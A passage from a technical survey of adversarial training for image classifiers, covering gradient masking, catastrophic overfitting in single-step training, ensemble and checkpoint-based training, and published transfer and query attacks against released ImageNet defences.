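- **A transferred or query attack beats a white-box one.** The defended Inception v3 in the table above shows this sign.
- **Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** A large gain from a random first step is a related clue. A small one means little, since undefended networks are also somewhat weaker against R+Step-LL.
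- **Accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network went from 86.2% at a budget of 2 to 88.7% at a budget of 8.
- **One step beats many.** The many-step attack has probably got stuck.
- **An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails.** An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.

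*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. It did not find this problem in PGD training.

A defence can pass these checks and still rely on gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one such defence, Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. Most of its apparent robustness comes from masking, and an attack that accounts for the defence's randomness when estimating gradients defeats it.

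### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

For a few years, many researchers thought that FGSM training didn't work. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) got it to work by changing each pixel by a random amount within the budget before taking the gradient step, then clipping the total change to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM training without the random start gave 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. The random start raised this to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%.

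Training took 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. But Wong and colleagues' own seven-step PGD run, with the same speed-ups, reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

The robustness was real, at least on a small scale. Wong and colleagues checked small MNIST networks with an exact method that covers every allowed change, so masked gradients couldn't inflate the results. They proved that for 96.8% of test images, no change within a budget of 0.1 could fool the FGSM-trained network, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network.

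R+FGSM training also began with a random step, but it failed because the network never trained on pixel changes between zero and the full budget. The random step moves each pixel up or down by exactly half the budget, and the gradient step moves it up or down by another half, so every pixel ends either where it started or at the edge of its range. In ten MNIST runs, R+FGSM training gave an average accuracy under PGD of 34.6%, with very large variation between runs. Starting from a random point anywhere within the budget raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full-sized gradient step raised it to 86.2%.

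Wong and colleagues also named the old failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first gains robustness to PGD and then abruptly loses it, while its accuracy on FGSM attacks jumps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction at both points, which is when FGSM works best. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

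A random start only postpones the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Training for longer also brings the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed it from the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

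### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by giving the network a wider variety of attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel changed by the maximum allowed amount. The network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD, so it didn't need training on smaller changes.

One proposed explanation for why random starts work is that they make the total change to the input smaller on average, and a gradient predicts the loss better over a short distance. When training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random-start version (45.4% compared with 45.6%).

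*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that random starts help a network recover after it begins to collapse. Its experiment trained a network using FGSM without random starts, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network that had trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was high on FGSM attacks of size 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network handles attacks at certain distances and fails in between. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2016 and chose a random budget for each training image. These findings are compatible with the experiment that forced pixels to the edge, if a fixed distance does harm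 mainly when a single gradient chooses the direction.

### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way across the budget:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. It prevented collapse even at 16/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Other remedies use larger random starts, penalize differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, or adjust the step size.

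Teymourian and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs little extra computation. Single-step training already computes one gradient to make the attack and another at the attacked image to update the weights, and their measure compares the directions of the two. In one CIFAR-10 run, the measure began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the gradients' directions diverge.

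*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from that average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but robustness fell by about three quarters. This is close to what we would expect from the two minima, and no barrier between them kept the network in the robust one.

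Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after every pass and, if it falls more than 8 points below its best, replace the weights with their running average. A weaker check can miss a collapse, since robust accuracy under three-step PGD was 86% after one. The reset failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with penalties that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

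### Single-step training under AutoAttack

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same small network, ResNet-18, the same training schedule and no extra data. The table shows a selection of its results, plus a later result from Pan. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
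|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 94 minutes |
| LIET (2025), which removes label information | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (2021), which penalizes output differences | 50.10% | 14.41% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 minutes |
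| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods also average their weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row. Single-step training matches that version of PGD on CIFAR-10 in about half the computing time, and it is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. It is also ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where Pan's method scores 20.47% and PGD with averaged weights scores 19.77%.

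These results make single-step training look safer than it is. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a collapse late in training doesn't lower the reported score. This is how FGSM without a random start can score 37%. Some methods, such as NuAT, also do well on one dataset and badly on another. ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay nearly linear, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with very large differences between runs.

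Pan's own method needs the same caution. Without the resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With them none did, but Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images, so the check would not have detected it. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark and took the competing scores from it. All of these results come from small networks trained without extra data, which score far below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with ten-step training. It is not known whether single-step training would match ten-step training at that scale.

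### What is left of the case for borrowed attacks

In 2017, a developer without enough compute for PGD training had a good reason to train on attacks generated against another, fixed model. The fixed model's gradients don't change as the new network trains, so the new network can't lower its loss by making those attacks weaker. Tramèr and colleagues thought that separating the attacks from the network being trained was the main benefit of their method, more than the variety of attacks it supplied.

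That reason is now much weaker, because a developer can get close to PGD's robustness with about half the computation, using only the network's own gradients and an occasional multi-step check. Borrowing attacks still has an advantage because no single-step method is guaranteed to avoid collapse, but borrowed attacks can miss the target's worst weaknesses.

Some of the best fast methods borrow only part of each attack. The prior-guided method starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training, then takes the gradient step with the current weights, which makes it partly grey-box. It reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 44 minutes of training. To justify the extra models, a developer who trains entirely on attacks from other models now has to show better results than methods like this, either under white-box attack or against the transfer attacks that such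 training is meant to stop.

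## Training against attacks from other pre-trained networks

In Ensemble Adversarial Training, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained could not influence those attacks. In 2017 they trained three ImageNet classifiers this way and released them. Other researchers have aimed new attacks at them ever since, so there is a lot of evidence about the defence from people trying to break it.

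### How each batch works

The developer starts with networks that already classify ImageNet photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary, undefended ones:

| Network in training | Fixed networks |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3; ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3; ResNet v2 with 50 layers; Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3; Inception ResNet v2 |

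A fixed network can have the same architecture as the one in training, but it has its own weights. Papers usually call the two defended Inception v3 networks "ens3" and "ens4". Those numbers include the network in training, so ens3 was trained with two fixed networks and ens4 with three.

For each batch of images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a source model at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
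2. Replace half of the images with attacked versions, using that source's gradients. The attack is Step-LL, a single step towards the class that the source considers least likely.
3. Leave the other half unaltered.
4. Update the weights of the network in training on the whole batch, using the correct labels.

With two fixed networks, about a third of the attacks still come from the network's own gradients. With three, the share is a quarter.

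Write $\delta(\theta_s)$ for the change that Step-LL computes on a source with weights $\theta_s$. On average, the training loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta, x + \delta(\theta_s), y\big)$$

When the source is the network itself ($\theta_s = \theta$), training can still move towards the degenerate minimum by weakening the attack. A fixed source prevents this because updating $\theta$ does not change $\delta(\theta_s)$, so the loss on the perturbed image can fall only if the network classifies it better. The network may still learn only the patterns that its sources produce, which is a reason to use several.

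The developer needs:

- labelled training images;
- the weights of at least one other network trained for the same task, which can be an ordinary public one;
- enough memory to hold all the networks at once, or enough storage for attacks computed in advance;
- time for extra passes over the data.

Nothing on this list comes from the attacker. The developer does have to bet that future attacks will resemble attacks on the fixed networks.

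In principle, the method takes less computation per batch than ordinary single-step training. The fixed networks never change, so the developer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set, and only every third or fourth batch needs a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Their Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for single-step training. They attributed the slower progress to the smaller batches and the harder examples. The difference was small for Inception ResNet v2, which needed 175 passes compared with about 160.

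### A bound on the error under future attacks

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one kind of data works on another. Treat each fixed network, together with the attack run on it, as a source of attacked images $\mathcal{A}_i$, and treat a future attacker as one more source, $\mathcal{A}^*$. Suppose a network $h$ trains on $N$ attacked images from $k$ fixed networks. Then, with probability at least $1-p$,

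$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

On the left is the expected error under the future attack. On the right, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error on the training attacks, and $R_N$ measures how easily networks of this architecture can fit random labels. The last two terms shrink as the number of training images grows. The discrepancy term, disc, doesn't:

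$$\text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\, \sup_{h_1, h_2} \Big| P_{\mathcal{A}_i}(h_1 = h_2) - P_{\mathcal{A}^*}(h_1 = h_2) \Big|$$

The discrepancy for source $i$ compares how often two networks with the architecture in question give the same answer on attacked images from that source and on the future attacker's images. It is the difference between these two rates for whichever pair of networks makes it largest, and the formula averages this over all the sources. Tramèr and colleagues interpret the term as small when networks rank similarly by how much each kind of attack harms them. If the training attacks do far more harm to one network than to another, the future attack should too.

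The theorem guarantees almost nothing against a much stronger attack. Suppose the error on the training attacks is 5%, and some pair of networks gives the same answers on 95% of the training attacks from every source but on only 15% of the stronger attacker's images. The discrepancy is then at least 0.8, so the bound allows an error of 85% or more. The developer can't measure the discrepancy in advance, because that requires examples of an attack that may not exist yet. The formula also covers every pair of networks that the architecture allows, including badly trained ones, so for a large network the discrepancy could be close to 1 even when the new attack is mild. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger guarantees were unattainable for ImageNet and ran experiments instead.

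### Results on ImageNet

They attacked 10,000 test images with a budget of 16/256. For the transfer attacks, they used three undefended networks that had not been used to generate attacks for training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on each network and on all three together, for a total of 20. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, counting only its first choice of label. The last column gives this share for the most damaging of the 20 transfer attacks.

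| Network and training | Clean images | Step-LL on the network itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
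| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method clearly beat single-step training against transfer attacks. The best network, Inception ResNet v2, misclassified 27.0% of images under the most damaging one, only 7.4 points more than its undefended counterpart misclassified with no attack. The method reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly.

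Adding a third fixed source to Inception v3 lowered the worst transfer error by 0.6 points, a change that chance could produce in a sample of this size. It also raised the error under the network's own Step-LL attack by 13.3 points, because the network saw its own attacks less often in training. Tramèr and colleagues base on these figures their view that separating the training attacks from the network matters more than varying them.

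Their results on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, only partly support this. For one small architecture, a single fixed source cut the worst transfer error from 29.3% to 17.2%, and three sources cut it to 14.5%. For another architecture, separation alone wasn't enough. The error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with a single fixed source, and fell to 29.8% with three.

The method also reduced gradient masking. On Inception v3, Step-LL reached 13% of the many-step attack's loss with two fixed source models and 18% with three, up from 7% with single-step training. A two-step attack was more effective than a single step from a random start, as expected when the gradients are informative.

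Informative gradients don't make a network robust, though. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that many-step and random-start white-box attacks succeeded about as often against ensemble training as against single-step training (an error rate of 64.8% for Inception v3 under the random-start attack). Vivek and colleagues later re-tested the ensemble method when they introduced Gray-box Adversarial Training.

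Tramèr and colleagues thought this weakness mattered little for a defence against attackers without the weights. A many-step attack helps such attackers only if it transfers, and in these tests it transferred badly. The most damaging of the 20 transfer attacks were FGSM attacks, which are single-step like those used in training. The test networks were also closely related to the fixed ones. The 101-layer ResNet v2, for instance, is a deeper version of a network that supplied training attacks. The good results therefore depended on many-step attacks continuing to transfer badly.

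### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent attackers soon tested the defence in a contest that Google Brain ran for the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers couldn't query the defences. The perturbation budget varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255, and a defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

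Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images had been chosen to be easy, and the network classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues then published the weights, and many of the leading teams built their defences on the network. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks.

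| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denoising network that removes the attack's changes | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The network dropped from first place to 56th between two rounds that tested different things. In the first round, attackers had to rely on transfer. By the final round, they could download the network's weights and attack it directly, and the winning attack team included all three of Tramèr and colleagues' networks among its sources. The 1.9% is therefore mostly evidence about white-box attacks, which nobody had claimed the network could resist. It also suggests that the team in 24th place owed much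 of its 53.6% to the random changes, which no attacker could predict exactly.

### Transfer attacks improve

The winning attack came from a team that went on to test it on these networks without using their weights. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, blamed the poor transfer of many-step attacks on greedy steps, which can end on a small peak in the source's loss. Their remedy is to keep a running total of the gradients:

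$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^t, y)}{\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^t, y)\big\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(g^{t+1}\big)$$

The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much the earlier ones count. In the competition, the team used ten steps with $\mu = 1$, so every past gradient counted as much as the newest one. A single unusual gradient then has little effect on the direction of the step.

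Attackers can also use several source models at once. Dong, Liao and colleagues averaged the networks' raw class scores and attacked the combined model, reasoning that a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. The table shows how often increasingly sophisticated attacks fooled the three released networks. The first three rows use undefended Inception ResNet v2 as the source.

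| Transfer attack | Inception v3, two fixed sources | Inception v3, three fixed sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Many-step FGSM | 8.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Many-step FGSM with momentum | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Momentum, image transformations and four sources | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |

Adding momentum nearly tripled the success rate of the many-step attack, but the defence still resisted it fairly well when the attack used one source network. The same momentum attack fooled other undefended networks 50.6% to 69.8% of the time.

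The last row comes from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), which uses it as a baseline for a stronger attack. That paper and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) both test on a common set of seven networks: four undefended ones and the three defended ones from Tramèr and colleagues. The attacker computes gradients only on the four undefended networks, using transformed copies of each image.

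Tramèr and colleagues had already used all four source architectures. Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 had supplied training attacks, and Inception v4 and the 101-layer ResNet v2 had been used in tests. The attackers succeeded by generating stronger attacks from these same architectures. In the theorem, $\mathcal{A}_i$ includes the attack method as well as the network, so a better method can make the discrepancy large even when the source model stays the same.

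Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, had another explanation for why attacks on undefended networks transferred poorly to defended ones. They compared which parts of an image each network relied on, and found that undefended networks largely agreed with one another while defended networks looked elsewhere. An attack fitted closely to the undefended networks' regions could therefore miss. Their attack looks for one change that works on many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so they use a shortcut that amounts to blurring the gradient of the original image:

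$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta_s, x, y)\big)$$

Here $W$ is a small grid of weights, largest at the centre, and $*$ is convolution, which replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The shortcut assumes that a network's gradients barely change when the image shifts by ten pixels or fewer. Using transfer alone, the best version of the attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. The eight included all three released networks, although the average could hide large differences between defences.

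Tramèr and colleagues updated their paper in April 2020 to cover these developments. The strongest transfer attack they knew of came from Dongxian Wu and colleagues. It uses gradients that pass through skip connections, the links in a residual network that let a signal bypass some of its layers. With a budget of 16/255, it cut the accuracy of the released Inception ResNet v2 to 22%. The worst known transfer error for the same weights had risen from 27% to 78% in three years. Tramèr and colleagues maintained that their training still helped somewhat against such attacks.

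In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) have since derived a bound for the attacker's side, which limits how badly an attack can do on a target it has never seen. The bound adds three terms, which measure how badly the attack does on its source models, how sharply the loss changes around the attacked image, and how much the sources differ from the target. An attacker can shrink the third term by choosing varied sources, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues recommend including adversarially trained networks, because their weaknesses differ from those of ordinary ones. The attacker has an advantage because the defender has to choose the fixed networks before training, while the attacker can choose source models afterwards, knowing what the defender did.

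### Query attacks

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need adversarial examples to transfer from another network. *Subspace Attack* (2019) compared three query attacks on the released Inception v3 trained against attacks from three fixed source networks, at a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. NES, which estimates the target's gradient from its outputs on slightly altered images, failed on 30.5% of images. Bandits-TD, a more efficient method, failed on 3.2%. The paper's own attack, which takes its search directions from the gradients of undefended networks, failed on 2.6%, with a median of 96 queries per image.

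*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and a slightly larger budget of 0.0625. Its attack reduced the accuracy of the same network from 73.4% to 1.8%. The defence had some effect, since the attack had to distort images more visibly than for an undefended network.

These results follow from the weakness to white-box attacks that Tramèr and colleagues had acknowledged. Damaging changes still existed close to each image, and training had only made them harder to find using other networks. Queries give the attacker information about the target's own loss. Tramèr and colleagues foresaw in 2017 that an attacker could combine queries with their random-start attack, but they left the experiment to others. An owner who relies on this kind of training must therefore also limit queries, or at least hide the scores.

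By the 2020 update, other researchers had made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that it superseded their own results and was now the best defence against a fixed type of perturbation, for both white-box and black-box attackers. Work on borrowed attacks continued, and a later defence, PubDef, trains on attacks from publicly available models.

### Defended networks as fixed sources

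Tramèr and colleagues' fixed networks were all undefended, and their training attacks all took a single step. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Taesik Na and colleagues instead used many-step attacks generated on an already defended network. They had found that many-step attacks transfer easily between networks trained with the same strategy, which suggests that attacks generated on one defended network should also work against the next network trained with that defence.

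Cascade adversarial training first trains one network adversarially and freezes it. A second network then trains from scratch on many-step attacks made on the first and single-step attacks made from its own gradients. A penalty keeps the second network's internal representation of each attacked image close to that of the clean original. Na and colleagues reported that this made networks more robust to many-step attacks but less robust to single-step ones. The developer also has to train two networks in sequence, unless a first network trained with the same defence is already available to download.

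## Training against earlier versions of the same network

Ensemble and cascade training both require at least one other trained network. A single training run already produces thousands of slightly different versions of a network, because the weights change with every update, and saving a few of them takes only storage. In Gray-box Adversarial Training (GAT), the developer computes attacks on these saved checkpoints. In Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples (ATTA), which has much stronger evidence behind it, the developer saves the old attacks and continues optimizing them against the current weights.

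### How GAT works

Vivek and colleagues wanted the variety of ensemble training without the cost of training each source network first. For each batch of images, GAT runs as follows:

1. Attack some of the images with FGSM, using the current weights.
2. Attack some others with FGSM, using the weights of one saved checkpoint.
3. Leave the rest unaltered.
4. Update the current weights on the whole batch, using the correct labels.
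5. Save the new weights as a checkpoint if the training loss, averaged over ten batches, has dropped by 0.2 since the last save. Stop saving once the loss has fallen below 0.5.

The developer switches to the next saved checkpoint after every quarter of a pass over the data, and returns to the first after using the last. Until a checkpoint is available, the developer uses the network's random starting weights.

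Saving checkpoints by loss rather than at regular intervals puts most of them early in the run, when the network changes fastest. Vivek and colleagues reasoned that checkpoints far apart in training would produce different attacks, and that late ones are too similar to be worth storing. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so a CIFAR-10 run should save about ten checkpoints. A CIFAR-100 run starts with a loss near 4.6 and should save about twenty. Both provide many more sources of attacks than ensemble training had, though the checkpoints from a run all share one architecture and one set of starting weights.

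Another advantage of early checkpoints is that their weights are fixed, so one saved before the network's own attacks weakened will keep producing useful attacks for the rest of the training run.

### Robustness plots

An FGSM-trained network can pass a test that uses only its own final gradients, so Vivek and colleagues proposed also testing it with attacks generated from earlier versions of itself. They saved the weights after each of 100 passes over the data, used each set of weights to run FGSM on the test images, and measured the finished network's accuracy on the perturbed images. A robustness plot shows this accuracy against the pass whose weights were used for the attack, with one curve for each perturbation budget.

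The paper calls these attacks "extended white-box" when the checkpoints share the target's architecture and training method, and "extended black-box" when either differs. Both are transfer attacks, since the attacker does not use the target's final weights.

For FGSM-trained networks, the plots have a deep valley on the left, where attacks from early checkpoints do far more damage than attacks from the final weights. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, and it takes little extra work to collect because many developers already save checkpoints. The plots also revealed a gap in the tests of ensemble training, since Tramèr and colleagues had attacked their networks only from fully trained sources. When Vivek and colleagues attacked ensemble-trained networks using early checkpoints of a network that had played no part in the training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped by 15 to 20 points.

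The lowest point on a curve is the worst-case performance, written $A_w$:

$$A_w(\varepsilon) = \min_i \; \text{accuracy of } \theta_{\text{final}} \text{ on } x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights saved after pass $i$. The table gives $A_w$ for each kind of training.

| Training | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
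|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.09% | 4.8% | 12.2% | 9.34% |
| FGSM | 44.04% | 18.58% | 56.09% | 22.87% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 35.65–37.43% | 14.26–15.98% | 53.96–56.11% | 31.01–34.84% |
| GAT | 65.43% | 67.41% | 79.28% | 60.81% |

GAT leads by more than 20 points in every column. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with ensemble training, GAT used a ResNet-18 and ensemble training used deeper ResNet-34s, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

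### Why the scores are too high

Vivek and colleagues reported 79.28% for GAT on CIFAR-10 in 2018, using a small network and no extra data. That score isn't comparable to the 75.28% that led RobustBench in July 2026, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, while every attack behind the GAT scores is a single FGSM step, though the weights used to compute it vary. Vivek and colleagues also left PGD-trained networks out of the comparison. They noted that PGD training is hard to scale to tasks like ImageNet, but Mądry and colleagues had already used it on CIFAR-10.

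A clearer warning sign of gradient masking appears on CIFAR-100, where $A_w$ rises from 65.43% at 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Attacks from a single checkpoint already leave 34.57% of the images misclassified at 8/255, so true worst-case accuracy at 16/255 is at most 65.43%, and $A_w$ overstates it by at least 1.98 points. The overstatement is probably much larger, because GAT's score hardly moves between 4/255 and 16/255, while that of the FGSM-trained network falls from 62.34% to 18.58%.

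Such a rise is label leaking under Vivek and colleagues' definition. They tried two FGSM variants that Kurakin and colleagues recommended to prevent it, but chose plain FGSM because it did more damage. On CIFAR-100, the GAT network may have learned to identify the label from the attack's changes to the image, which would be easier when those changes are larger.

$A_w$ has other weaknesses as a worst-case measure. It takes one minimum for the whole test set, so the attacker must use the same checkpoint for every image. An attacker who could choose the most damaging checkpoint for each image would do at least as well and probably better. The extended white-box test also attacks each network with its own checkpoints, so different networks face different attackers. A training method that makes those checkpoints produce weaker attacks will get a higher score, even if the final network is no harder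 to fool.

The extended white-box test also resembles GAT's training, since both use FGSM attacks from the network's own earlier weights. Vivek and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint after every 0.4 drop in loss, instead of every 0.2, made the valley on CIFAR-10 deeper and wider. They took this as a sign that the longer gaps miss useful sources of attacks, but it could also mean that the network mainly resists attacks from weights close to those used in its training. The plots for GAT also show no deep valley when the attacks come from checkpoints of ordinary or FGSM-trained networks, so the protection extends beyond its own training run, at least against FGSM.

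### The missing PGD test

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), Vivek and Babu, from the same group, later ran the kind of test that GAT needed, but on other methods. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a 20-step momentum attack transferred from an ordinary VGG-11 network.

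| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM on the network itself | 20-step PGD on the network itself | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.00% | 31.61% |
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% | 76.35% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 92.75–93.11% | 59.56–63.40% | 0.85–7.11% | 80.35–84.35% |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% | 82.82% |

Ensemble training is the method here most similar to GAT, since it also combines FGSM attacks on the current network with FGSM attacks on other, fixed weights. The ensemble-trained networks looked more robust than the PGD-trained one under FGSM, but they lost almost all their accuracy under PGD. Against the transfer attack, which was fairly weak by later standards, they did about as well as the PGD-trained network.

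That comparison does not include GAT. Vivek and Babu also cite GAT in their paper on dropout scheduling but do not test it. The group's code repository, val-iisc's *Gray-box Adversarial Training (GAT)*, provides trained weights but lists no PGD results. "GAT" also often refers to Guided Adversarial Training, an unrelated single-step method by Sriramanan and colleagues that changes the loss.

GAT's accuracy under PGD is therefore unknown, but probably low. Like ensemble training, GAT never trains the network on multi-step attacks, and the CIFAR-100 result suggests label leaking. Using more sources might help, but it would have to raise accuracy from single figures to match PGD training.

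The group's own later methods went back to the current network. In the paper on regularizers, Vivek and Babu observed that the loss of a PGD-trained network rises steadily as the FGSM budget grows, while that of an FGSM-trained network does not. One of their methods enforces this property. It computes the average FGSM loss at a small and a large budget, and trains on

$$L_{\text{large}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{small}} - \tau L_{\text{large}}\big)$$

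with $\tau$ below 1. The second term adds a penalty unless the larger attack does clearly more damage. GAT's CIFAR-100 network would have failed a similar check on its accuracy.

This penalty gave 40.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Another penalty, which keeps the network's raw scores under FGSM close to those under R+FGSM, gave 49.07%, about the same as PGD training. Neither method needs old weights. In the dropout paper, Vivek and Babu also used borrowed attacks to monitor training. They made FGSM attacks on an ordinary network and tracked how much loss these caused in the network being trained. This loss began to rise at about the point where attacks made on the network itself began to weaken, so a developer could use it to detect that training was going wrong.

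### Reusing old attacks in ATTA

Zheng and colleagues first measured how well attacks made against a network still work after it has been trained further. They trained a network with ten-step PGD and saved checkpoints after each of the three passes over the data before the final one. They then attacked these checkpoints with 20-step PGD and calculated the ratio between the damage to each checkpoint and the damage the same attacks did to the final network, with 1 meaning equal damage. They measured damage both by the number of misclassified images and by the loss. Every ratio was above 0.93 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained separately with the same method but different random seeds gave lower ratios.

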